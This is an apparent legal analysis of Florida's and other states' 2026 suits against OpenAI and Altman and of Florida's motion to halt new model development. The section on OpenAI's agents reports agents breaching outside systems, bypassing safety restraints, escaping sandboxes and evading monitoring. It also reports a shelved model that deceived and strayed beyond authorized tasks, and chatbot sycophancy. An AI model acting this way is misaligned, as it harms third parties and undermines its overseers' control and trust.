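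Foreseeability is harder for both sides. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI can foresee that some of them will plan crimes with its help, but it can't easily foresee which ones. If the general risk were enough for a conviction, makers of search engines, maps and phones could be convicted too. Defenders of the proposal can answer that a chatbot, unlike a map, can respond to what a user has just said about himself. That answer is stronger when the user has revealed a plan than when he has only asked factual questions.

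The third objection is that companies would block or report too much. A developer facing conviction for any helpful answer would have good reason to refuse questions from hunters, crime novelists and people researching their own legal troubles. It might also report many more conversations to the police, which could deter suicidal users from talking about how they feel, and some of them might not tell anyone else. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* notes that the proposal does not explain how companies would separate lawful from unlawful use while protecting privacy and free speech.

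Legislators could meet much of this criticism by requiring proof of knowledge and protecting companies that take reasonable precautions. But such a law might not cover a case like the Florida State shooting, unless investigators find that someone at OpenAI knew about the conversations in time. It would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, since they wouldn't know about the ones they hadn't read. Recklessness would be a better standard, because prosecutors could then convict a company that understood the danger and chose not to look.

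## Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Uthmeier filed the civil case on June 1, 2026, against Altman and five OpenAI entities in the circuit court for Highlands County, a rural part of central Florida. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) runs to 83 pages and makes ten claims, or counts. Four rest on FDUTPA, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. To win, the state needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not. It does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a person to die, and for most of its claims it is enough that the defendants should have known about the danger.

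The state alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it made serious mistakes, helped users who were suicidal or planning violence, and kept people talking by flattering them. Much of the support for these allegations comes from press reports, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. Apart from the defendants' public statements, the state pleads all of it "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the facts but has not yet proved them, as is normal at this stage. At trial the state will need witnesses and internal documents, because a magazine's account of what OpenAI's staff said is hearsay.

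### The consumer protection counts

FDUTPA bans business practices that are deceptive, unfair or unconscionable, and the state accuses OpenAI of all three.

The deception claim is the most straightforward. The state must prove that OpenAI said, did or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment. It doesn't have to prove that anyone in Florida believed a particular advertisement. The state cites a LinkedIn post telling parents that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default, Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements in which families use ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business. It alleges that none of the advertisements disclosed that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A study by the BBC and other broadcasters found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, and judges in Florida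 and elsewhere have punished lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

But much of this is ordinary salesmanship. Courts don't treat vague praise as deceptive if no reasonable buyer would take it literally, and the line about Ph.D.s may well be such praise. ChatGPT has also long displayed a warning that it can make mistakes. The promise to parents is better evidence because a jury can compare it with what the product did. The complaint describes researchers who posed as teenagers and obtained personalized plans for drug use and self-injury, usually after a brief warning.

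The state also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week so that it could launch a day before Google. That would be careless, but it would be deceptive only if OpenAI told consumers that its testing was adequate. The closest thing to such a claim in the complaint is the company's published Preparedness Framework, which required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, but few consumers will have read it.

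To show unfairness, the state relies on two tests that Florida courts have used. Under the first, a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. A jury could find that a chatbot designed to keep lonely teenagers talking meets this test. The second requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the benefits do not outweigh. The complaint describes the injuries at length but barely addresses the benefits, and OpenAI could call many Floridians to testify that they use ChatGPT to study, write or run a business. The state would do better to challenge particular practices, such as letting young children use ChatGPT without checking their age, because those have few benefits.

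The unconscionability count adds little. Under the test the state quotes, it must show both that consumers had no meaningful choice and that the contract terms unreasonably favored OpenAI. Take-it-or-leave-it terms may satisfy the first requirement. The state addresses the second by repeating its allegation that OpenAI misled people about safety, but it doesn't identify any unfair term.

FDUTPA does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, which is a problem for all of these counts, and the complaint does not address it. The exclusion matters because the state's strongest facts are deaths. The state can answer that it seeks penalties and a court order under the statute, not compensation for the bereaved. But it also seeks damages under FDUTPA, and OpenAI can argue that those parts of the case are in substance injury claims.

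### The count built on COPPA

The remaining FDUTPA count is based on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). A company that breaks another law against unfair or deceptive practices also violates FDUTPA, and the state says OpenAI broke COPPA. COPPA requires an online service to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from children under 13. It applies to operators of services aimed at children and to any other operator with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child.

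The Florida Attorney General alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, that it begins collecting data with a user's first message, and that its memory feature stores what account holders reveal. If so, the lack of parental consent should be easy to prove, but it will be harder to prove OpenAI's actual knowledge that a user was under 13. The state infers this knowledge from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT, but knowing that some users are under 13 is different from knowing that a particular user is. COPPA doesn't require a general-audience service to ask users their age, so the missing age check, one of the state's main grievances, makes it harder to prove that OpenAI knew. Conversations in OpenAI's possession in which children told ChatGPT their age would be much better evidence.

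Courts can take years to resolve whether a company must comply with COPPA. In 2026, years after a group of states sued Meta, a federal judge found that the two sides still disputed facts that would determine whether the law applied to the company.

### Negligence and product liability

Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Florida law generally imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. That helps the state, because OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes when a user entered unsafe input. The rushed testing of GPT-4o is evidence of a breach. For gross negligence, the state must also prove a conscious disregard for people's safety, and it relies on the allegation that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing.

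These counts are most vulnerable on causation, which is easiest to prove when someone acts on a wrong answer. According to the complaint, a Texas teenager named Sam Nelson died after ChatGPT told him he could safely take kratom, a herbal supplement, with Xanax. But the Florida deaths the complaint describes most fully are killings, in which another person chose to commit a crime. OpenAI can also repeat its argument, reported by Law360, that it could not have known the Florida State gunman's plan.

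It is also unclear whose losses the state can claim. Injured people and bereaved families can sue for themselves, and several have. The attorney general asserts a broad power to bring common-law claims in the public interest, but courts usually expect a state that sues for its people to have an interest separate from theirs, such as extra spending on hospitals or policing. The negligence counts refer to damage suffered by the state but don't itemize it.

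Product liability is attractive to the state because it does not require proof that OpenAI was careless. To prove defective design, the state must show that ChatGPT is a product, that it was unreasonably dangerous when OpenAI released it, and that the defect caused an injury. The state argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm, which seems right.

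It is less certain that ChatGPT is a product at all. OpenAI says it isn't, and Florida devotes a single sentence of its complaint to asserting that it is. The state has some support from a 2025 ruling, in which a federal judge in Orlando let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after a Florida boy's suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. But Florida has made its position more awkward by calling ChatGPT a service in one count and a product in two others. It uses the first label because COPPA applies to websites and online services. An app can be both, but OpenAI will surely point out the difference.

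The state also needs a convincing account of what a safer ChatGPT would look like. It proposes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features", and says that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, though that concerns management rather than design. The complaint's better example is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with and flatter its user. A Washington Post review of 47,000 conversations found that ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made it insincerely supportive, and withdrew the update within days, so a less flattering chatbot was plainly possible.

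In the same count, the state lists human extinction among ChatGPT's risks, citing the defendants' own warnings. This claim comes closest to the worries about frontier AI, but it fits poorly in a product liability case. Product liability law compensates people for injuries that have already happened, so a jury cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that a later model might cause.

The failure-to-warn count depends on whether a warning would have changed the outcome. A parent warned that chatbots can create dependence might have limited a child's use, but the same warning would not have stopped a gunman. The people he shot were not relying on ChatGPT.

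### Fraud and public nuisance

Fraud is harder to prove than deception under FDUTPA. The state must show that OpenAI knowingly made a false statement about something important, intending people to act on it, and that someone relied on it and suffered as a result. The state relies mainly on OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI can defend the word "helps". The state also alleges that the company "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but if OpenAI only should have known, it was careless rather than fraudulent. Florida's court rules require a plaintiff to set out fraud in detail, but the complaint names no Floridian who relied on the statement. A judge could easily dismiss this count and allow the state to rewrite it.

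For public nuisance, the state must prove that OpenAI interfered with a public right. The state cites health and safety, and relies on all the conduct behind the other nine counts. OpenAI can reply that a private conversation that harms one user is a private injury, and that many such injuries still don't amount to interference with a public right.

Courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers the sale of lawful products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court ruled that it does not and threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun manufacturers, partly because the manufacturers did not control what criminals did with the guns. The judges also objected that the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI could similarly argue that Florida is trying to regulate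 AI through the courts.

The argument about control is weaker for OpenAI. A gunmaker doesn't control a pistol after selling it, but ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and the company can change the model's behavior at any time. New Mexico has also shown that a nuisance claim against an online company can succeed. In August 2026, it won an order requiring Meta to pay $567 million to abate a public nuisance, in addition to a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

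### Why the state sued Altman personally

Florida courts hold a corporate officer liable under FDUTPA if he took part in the wrongful conduct, or knew about it and had the authority to control it. The Florida Attorney General therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production, directed its safety policies and cut short the testing of GPT-4o. He is a defendant in every count except fraud.

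The testing allegation matters most because it concerns a decision that Altman allegedly made himself. Much of the other material about him concerns his character, including about eight pages on complaints from colleagues at his first startup, his departure from the startup incubator Y Combinator, and the OpenAI board's decision to fire him in November 2023, days before he returned. Florida's evidence rules generally bar a party from arguing that someone lied on one occasion because he is the sort of person who lies. The former directors' accounts of how he misled them about safety reviews are more useful because they concern what he knew about products that Floridians went on to use.

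Altman may be able to get the claims against him dismissed before a court considers their merits. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman sued the president of a convenience store chain, who worked in Texas, over an attack at a Florida store. The Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over him because he had acted only for his company and outside Florida. Altman likewise made his decisions about ChatGPT for OpenAI in California. Florida courts recognize an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, so the state's choice to leave him out of its fraud count is odd. The state can still argue that the deception count accuses him of knowing misconduct.

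The case against OpenAI would continue if Altman were dismissed as a defendant. An injunction against a company normally also binds officers who know about it. Suing Altman personally mainly gives the state leverage, because a defendant whose own money is at stake has more reason to settle.

### What the state wants, and how the penalties add up

The complaint asks for damages, civil penalties, legal costs and permanent injunctions. The injunctions would require OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and begin warning about them. They would also bar it from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying parents and getting their verifiable consent, and would let parents review the data collected. The complaint's requests do not mention new models, but Florida's September 28 motion added a demand that OpenAI stop developing them without outside guardrails.

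The state also asks for punitive damages, but Florida law doesn't let a plaintiff claim them until a judge has seen evidence that would support them. That is probably why several counts only reserve the right to claim them.

FDUTPA allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that it was treating consumers unfairly. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has "tens of thousands" of users under 13 in Florida. Suppose there are 20,000, and the state proves that OpenAI collected their data unlawfully. If the decision to operate without parental consent is one violation, the maximum penalty is $10,000. If each child counts as a violation, the maximum is $200 million. If each child had 50 conversations and each conversation counts, there are a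 million violations and the maximum is $10 billion.

A judge would be unlikely to impose the last figure, because the $10,000 is a maximum and both the US and Florida constitutions forbid excessive fines. But courts sometimes count many violations. New Mexico's consumer law caps penalties at $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million penalty against Meta implies at least 75,000 violations. OpenAI therefore has good reason to contest how violations are counted, even if it expects to lose on some of the facts.

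### The fight over which court would hear the case

Florida had learned from its case against Meta that it could lose control over where a case was heard if it brought a federal children's privacy claim. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, lets a state attorney general sue, but only in federal court. In 2023 Florida's previous attorney general, Ashley Moody, sued Meta under COPPA in a federal court in Florida, and the suit soon went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California, who was handling similar cases. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that Rogers refused to send it back for trial. She held that COPPA generally requires a state to sue where the defendant is located, and that having one Meta subsidiary incorporated in Florida was not enough. The state would have to refile somewhere appropriate, such as Northern California.

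The complaint against OpenAI appears to be drafted to keep the case out of federal court. In paragraph 30, the state says that it is suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida", disclaims any federal claim and explains that it cites federal statutes only as evidence of public policy and proper standards. It repeats the disclaimer in the COPPA count. Florida wanted to use COPPA's rules without invoking the states' right to sue under COPPA, which would have taken the case to federal court.

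OpenAI removed the case to federal court on July 2. It argued that the COPPA count arose under federal law, whatever the state called it, and that the federal court should hear the other nine counts too. The argument has some support in *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), under which a state-law claim can belong in federal court if it depends on a disputed federal question that matters to the federal system as a whole, and if hearing it would not upset the division of work between state and federal courts. To win its COPPA count, Florida must prove that OpenAI violated COPPA. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also called the application of COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" a novel question.

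But the Supreme Court applies the *Grable* rule to only a small group of cases. In 1986 it held that relying on a violation of federal labeling law was not enough to put a negligence suit against a drug company in federal court. If every such suit could move to federal court, federal judges would hear a large share of ordinary injury cases.

Florida asked Judge Cannon on July 10 to send the case back to state court. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), and accused the company of trying to delay the case. Breckenridge reported that Florida also asked for its legal costs and described COPPA as one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims. That description fits the complaint as a whole better than the COPPA count, which has no other basis.

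Cannon sent the case back to state court in September, after it had spent about ten weeks in federal court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that she found both that her court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law and that complete preemption did not apply. A defendant generally can't appeal a remand based on lack of jurisdiction, so OpenAI had little chance of reversing it.

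In state court, Florida gained a local jury, and a state judge to interpret its consumer law. It also reduced the risk that the suit would be moved to California and grouped with other cases, as the Meta suit had been. OpenAI would probably have preferred a federal judge for the opposite reasons. As more states sue, OpenAI also has an interest in a single court deciding how COPPA applies to chatbots.

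### The preemption defense that remains

When Cannon rejected complete preemption under COPPA, she decided only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still argue before the Highlands County judge that federal law overrides Florida's claim, and state judges routinely decide such defenses.

COPPA may give OpenAI a defense because the statute bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its own treatment of the same conduct. OpenAI could argue that Congress let states enforce the children's privacy rules in federal court, after notifying the Federal Trade Commission, and that Florida is evading this system by seeking $10,000 penalties in its own courts. Florida could reply that punishing only what COPPA already forbids is not inconsistent with the statute. A federal appeals court in California accepted that reasoning in *Jones v. Google* (2023) and allowed state-law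 claims that matched COPPA's requirements. Florida judges don't have to follow that decision, but they will probably take it seriously.

The defense may be stronger against the state's allegation, in its unfairness count, that OpenAI failed to verify users' ages. COPPA does not require general-audience services to do this, so OpenAI could argue that Florida is adding a duty that Congress chose not to impose. Even if OpenAI won on both points, it would still face the claims about misleading advertisements, unsafe design and inadequate testing, which do not depend on COPPA.

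### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has given its fullest public defense in response to a later group of suits. On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it separately in their own courts, making similar claims about safety and deception. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

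OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It listed parental controls, reminders to take a break, and versions of its models suited to younger users. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which quotes the statement, adds that the company had introduced a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens in August.

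Those protections could help OpenAI resist an injunction, since a judge has less reason to forbid a practice that has stopped. They do little to reduce penalties for earlier years. The state may also struggle to use them as an admission, because Florida's evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from citing later safety improvements as proof of negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't punished for making them. But if OpenAI claimed that it could not have introduced the protections sooner, the state could use them to answer that claim.

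OpenAI's objection that it was singled out has some merit. Several studies that Florida cites surveyed teenagers about AI companions or tested a range of chatbots, and the state will have to show how much of the harm came from ChatGPT. But a state doesn't have to sue every company at once, and OpenAI makes the most widely used chatbot. Its other defenses, including free speech and Section 230, would apply to its rivals too.

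### The Texas suit

Texas followed on October 23, when its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and Altman in Collin County, near Dallas. Ashley Keller, a private attorney listed among Florida's counsel on its complaint, also represents Texas, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. The two cases also share a good deal of language. Both accuse OpenAI of "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users" and quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

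Texas brings only two counts, compared with Florida's ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). One rests on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which also allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The other uses the SCOPE Act, a Texas law on protecting minors online. Texas leaves out negligence, product liability and nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that OpenAI legally caused a particular death, but it gives up the damages those claims might have brought.

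Texas's consumer law may also require less proof than Florida's. According to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026), the state reads its statute as covering deceptive statements even if no consumer relied on them or suffered harm. Florida must show that a practice was likely to mislead consumers to their detriment. If Texas courts accept the state's reading, Paxton could win based on the wording of OpenAI's safety claims, without much evidence about what happened to users.

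The SCOPE Act protects minors up to 18, whereas COPPA stops at 13. Because it is a state law, it also gives OpenAI less reason to ask for a federal court. Texas alleges that OpenAI neither verifies who a child's parent is nor gives verified parents the tools the law requires. But in August, MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026) reported that the state had asked a federal appeals court to revisit a challenge to the act involving Section 230. If Texas loses the relevant parts of the act, it will have to rely on the deception count.

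Paxton's motives are more open to suspicion than his claims. He was running for the US Senate when he sued, and Klibanoff notes that his campaign had backing from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make sexual deepfakes, including of children. These facts make OpenAI's complaint about selective enforcement easier to believe, though they are not a defense to the allegations.

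Texas's suit included demands about new models from the start. Texas wants the court to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texas users until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed its safeguards and agreed to the release. Florida's September motion, as summarized in Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, would block OpenAI from *developing* models without third-party guardrails. Under the Texas proposal, OpenAI could finish training a model in California and offer it in the other 49 states while it waited for approval.

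## Florida's request that a court halt OpenAI's new models

Florida filed its motion for a temporary injunction on September 28, 2026, less than three weeks after the news that its suit was returning to Highlands County. If the judge grants it, the orders will bind OpenAI and Altman until the case ends, which may take years. Some coverage, such as WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), described an emergency order, and Walker and Lotz corrected their own article on this point. A Florida judge can grant a true emergency request before hearing from the defendant, but on an ordinary motion OpenAI gets notice and a chance to answer.

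### What the state wants the judge to order

Stan and Rohrer's *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (2026) between them describe six orders. The state wants the judge to stop OpenAI from:

- developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
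- falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable
- giving ChatGPT human attributes, including first-person language
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

The order on young children's data would change the least, because it largely restates COPPA and because the June complaint asked for a similar permanent order.

Whether the advertising order is as modest as it looks depends on its wording. In his video about the motion, Uthmeier said "no more calling this product safe, accurate or reliable", which would ban the words even where they are true. If OpenAI published a sound test in which ChatGPT answered 98% of questions about drug interactions correctly, Uthmeier's version might stop the company from advertising the result, while an order against false claims would allow it. But an order that forbids only false advertising repeats what FDUTPA already forbids,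 and courts dislike injunctions that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. The state would do better to list the particular claims it wants barred, such as the promise to parents that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default.

Keeping minors off ChatGPT goes further than anything the legislature considered in 2026. SB 482 would have let a 15-year-old use a companion chatbot with a parent's consent, and Rohrer mentions no such exception in the motion. Under a flat ban, parents could not let their children use ChatGPT even for algebra, and OpenAI could not offer Florida teenagers the version it introduced for them in August. The company would also have to identify minors, so some adults would probably have to prove their age.

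The order on human attributes is the hardest to picture in practice. ChatGPT could stop using the first person, so that "I think the second recipe is better" would become "The second recipe is better". But that sounds more certain, so a rule meant to stop people from trusting a machine too much could make its guesses look like facts. The hourly reminders in SB 482 would have avoided this problem.

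A judge would have similar difficulty forbidding chatbots from prolonging conversations. A chatbot that ends every answer by offering another is plainly soliciting engagement, but asking a user with chest pain how long it has lasted also prolongs the conversation and helps the user. A judge could more easily forbid specific features, such as appeals to stay when a user says goodbye.

### Who would judge the guardrails

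The development order depends on what "independent safety guardrails" means, and press accounts describe them differently. Rohrer refers to independent safety mechanisms, while Law360 refers to third-party guardrails. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* adds that OpenAI would need third-party "approval". Neither Rohrer nor the Free Press Journal names who would decide whether a guardrail is good enough.

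A guardrail can be a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, training that makes a model refuse them, or a monitor that shuts down a system when it strays from its task. If "independent" means only that someone outside OpenAI supplies or checks the guardrails, the company could hire a contractor and continue its research. If it means outside approval, a third party could block that research. Texas's request for a court-approved evaluator is clearer on this point.

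Florida's procedural rules will force the state to be specific about what it wants forbidden. Plaintiffs of all kinds seek temporary injunctions under Rule 1.610, as Equal Ground Education Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2026) did in a suit against Florida's secretary of state and legislature. The rule requires the judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. A defendant who breaks an injunction is in contempt of court and shouldn't have to guess what it forbids. An order that mentioned "independent safety guardrails" without further detail would probably not survive an appeal.

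The order would also need to define "development." AI companies constantly train small experimental models and revise the ones they have released, sometimes to make them safer. If every revision counted as a new model, the order would delay safety fixes as well as other updates.

A judge in Highlands County is unlikely to have the expertise to supervise this work, but could appoint someone who does. FDUTPA lets a court appoint a magistrate in a case the attorney general brings. The Microsoft antitrust case is a loose federal precedent. A committee of three software experts spent years checking that the company complied with a 2002 judgment. But Microsoft had agreed to most of the judgment's terms, and the experts did not decide whether it could build the next version of Windows.

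### What OpenAI's agents did

The June complaint mostly concerned conversations. In the motion, the state adds incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents breached Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and attacked RubyGems, a service through which programmers share code. They also tried to hack US government websites, and one gained unauthorized access to a site run by Australia's health department. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI says that its models bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks in several of the incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

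Uthmeier described the Australian incident as a break-in to a government health care system. Stan identifies the site as a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A judge would want to know what the agent could see or change there, because an intruder in a statistics portal may do far less harm than one in a hospital's network.

The state also relies on an Axios report, published two days before the motion, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including agents escaping sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to evade monitoring. The public had known of only dozens. This is alarming, but the total is a poor measure of danger because it covers two companies and incidents of very different severity, and most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused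 harm outside the companies. The gap between the two figures is better evidence of how little the public knew about how often models misbehave, which helps the state's claim that OpenAI misled people about safety.

At a contested hearing, the state will need evidence that is admissible in a Florida court. A news article usually isn't proof of what it reports, but the state can generally use OpenAI's own statements against it because OpenAI is a party. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which is one of the defendants. In September he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A judge might treat these statements as the foundation's if they concerned matters within his role there. Jacob Coxon,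 who said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", is a former OpenAI researcher, so the state would probably have to call him as a witness.

### Tied to the mast

The state's boldest argument is that OpenAI has already agreed that it should be restrained. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers write of the defendants, referring to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The lawyers also say the defendants concede that their service threatens humanity's survival. In his video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down.

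This argument is stronger politically than legally. Defendants often consent to injunctions, but they do so by signing an agreement with specific terms. When AI companies call for regulation, they usually mean rules for every developer, and supporting such rules is not the same as agreeing to be restricted alone. If only OpenAI stopped, its competitors could hire its staff, take its customers and continue the same research, so the danger the state describes might fall only slightly.

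The state has a good reply, though it is a moral argument. A company that believes its work could end in catastrophe should take precautions even if its rivals don't stop, and a court can act only against the defendants in front of it.

OpenAI's warnings are more useful to the state as evidence. The company would have difficulty dismissing the risk of losing control of AI as fanciful, because its leaders have described that risk for years. But the same warnings weaken the deception claims, because OpenAI can say that it never hid the danger. The state would have to answer that a parent who reads a reassuring page about parental controls has probably not read Altman's interviews about extinction.

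### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

By the time Uthmeier filed, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models. It said it would resume only after adding safeguards and making "alignment improvements" (changes that make a model more likely to do what its developers intend).

On the day of the motion, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

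OpenAI can present this as proof that its safety process works. Its staff tested a model, disliked the results and held it back without a court order. The state can say that OpenAI had already built the model, and that a model which exceeds its instructions can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. The state's argument is much stronger if some of the agents in the incidents ran on unreleased models, because a rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

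Courts also tend to discount voluntary restraint, since a defendant who stops on his own can start again once the court is no longer involved. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company may well have fixed the earlier model's problems, but it decided when its restraint on releases would end, and Florida wants someone else to have a say in that decision.

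### Florida's test for a temporary injunction

To get an injunction before trial, a plaintiff in Florida normally has to establish that it is substantially likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that no legal remedy (usually money) would be adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. The judge must make factual findings on all four, and appeals courts reverse injunctions that lack them.

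The test for an injunction is easier to meet when a government is enforcing the law. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995), a Florida appeals court held that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, judges presume irreparable harm and don't consider whether other remedies are available. The reasoning is that the legislature, by banning something, has already decided that it is harmful. For example, a county that wants to stop someone from building a garage without a permit doesn't have to prove that the garage will cause damage that money can't repair.

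The presumption should help Florida with false advertising and children's data, because FDUTPA bans deceptive and unfair practices. It should help much less with the development order, because Florida's legislature has never decided that training a model without outside guardrails is harmful. OpenAI can therefore argue that the state must prove irreparable harm to get that order. The presumption also doesn't help Florida establish the other two factors.

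To show a substantial likelihood of success, the state needs one strong count to support each order, not a probable win on all ten. The claim that OpenAI misled parents about teenagers' safety is promising and would justify limits on advertising. The children's data order depends on proof that OpenAI knew it was dealing with users under 13. Uthmeier called the June suit a first in the nation, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). That novelty is a disadvantage here, because it is difficult to meet this standard with a theory that no court has tested.

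*Irreparable harm.* If a chatbot encourages a child's suicide, no later judgment can undo the death, so the state could show irreparable harm to minors even if the court does not presume it. OpenAI may ask why the state waited almost four months to request protection it called urgent. The suit was in federal court for ten of those weeks, which partly excuses the delay, and some of the agent incidents came to light only in August and September.

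The state bases its request for the development order on a disaster that may never happen, a permanent loss of control over AI. That loss would be irreparable by definition, but courts look for likely harm and usually refuse injunctions based on speculation. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court set aside limits on the Navy's use of sonar, holding that a possibility of irreparable injury was not enough. Florida courts take a similar view.

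One can object that this standard handles catastrophes badly, because a small chance of an enormous loss may matter more than a near-certain small one. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed a formula in 1986 that takes the size of the loss into account. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H₁ is the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the injunction, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose that Florida has a 5% chance of ultimately winning the development order and that a wrongful halt would cost OpenAI $10 billion. The order is then justified if H₁ exceeds $190 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance, before trial, of a disaster costing $200 trillion comes to $200 billion, so the state wins. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the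 figure is $20 billion and it loses.

Florida courts don't use this formula, and the example shows why a judge might not want to. The result depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure to within a factor of ten. The calculation also assumes that the order would remove the whole risk, which it wouldn't if other developers kept building new models. And a court that accepted this reasoning would have to take seriously any plaintiff who described a large enough catastrophe.

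*No adequate legal remedy.* Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation might deter misleading advertisements, but they cannot make up for a child's death, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to impose them. This factor adds little to the dispute about irreparable harm, and the presumption applies to both.

*The public interest.* Many Floridians use ChatGPT for work or study, and a halt to new models would deny them improvements, possibly including safer behavior. But everyone has an interest in not being harmed by a system its makers can't control. A judge must also consider whether to leave the weighing of these interests to legislators, who can consider evidence beyond what the two parties present.

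A private plaintiff who obtains a temporary injunction normally has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Rule 1.610 lets the judge excuse the state from posting one. Without a bond, OpenAI might never recover its losses if it stopped work for two years and then won, which is another reason for caution.

### Can a case about ChatGPT reach unreleased models?

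The state has two kinds of evidence, which don't connect well. The first, about children, flattery and false reassurance, concerns ChatGPT and its users. The second, about agents, supports outside control of development, but the known victims are companies and governments that temporarily lost control of their own systems. No one has reported that they bought anything from OpenAI because of a misleading advertisement. FDUTPA was written for buyers and sellers, so it fits the first kind of evidence much better.

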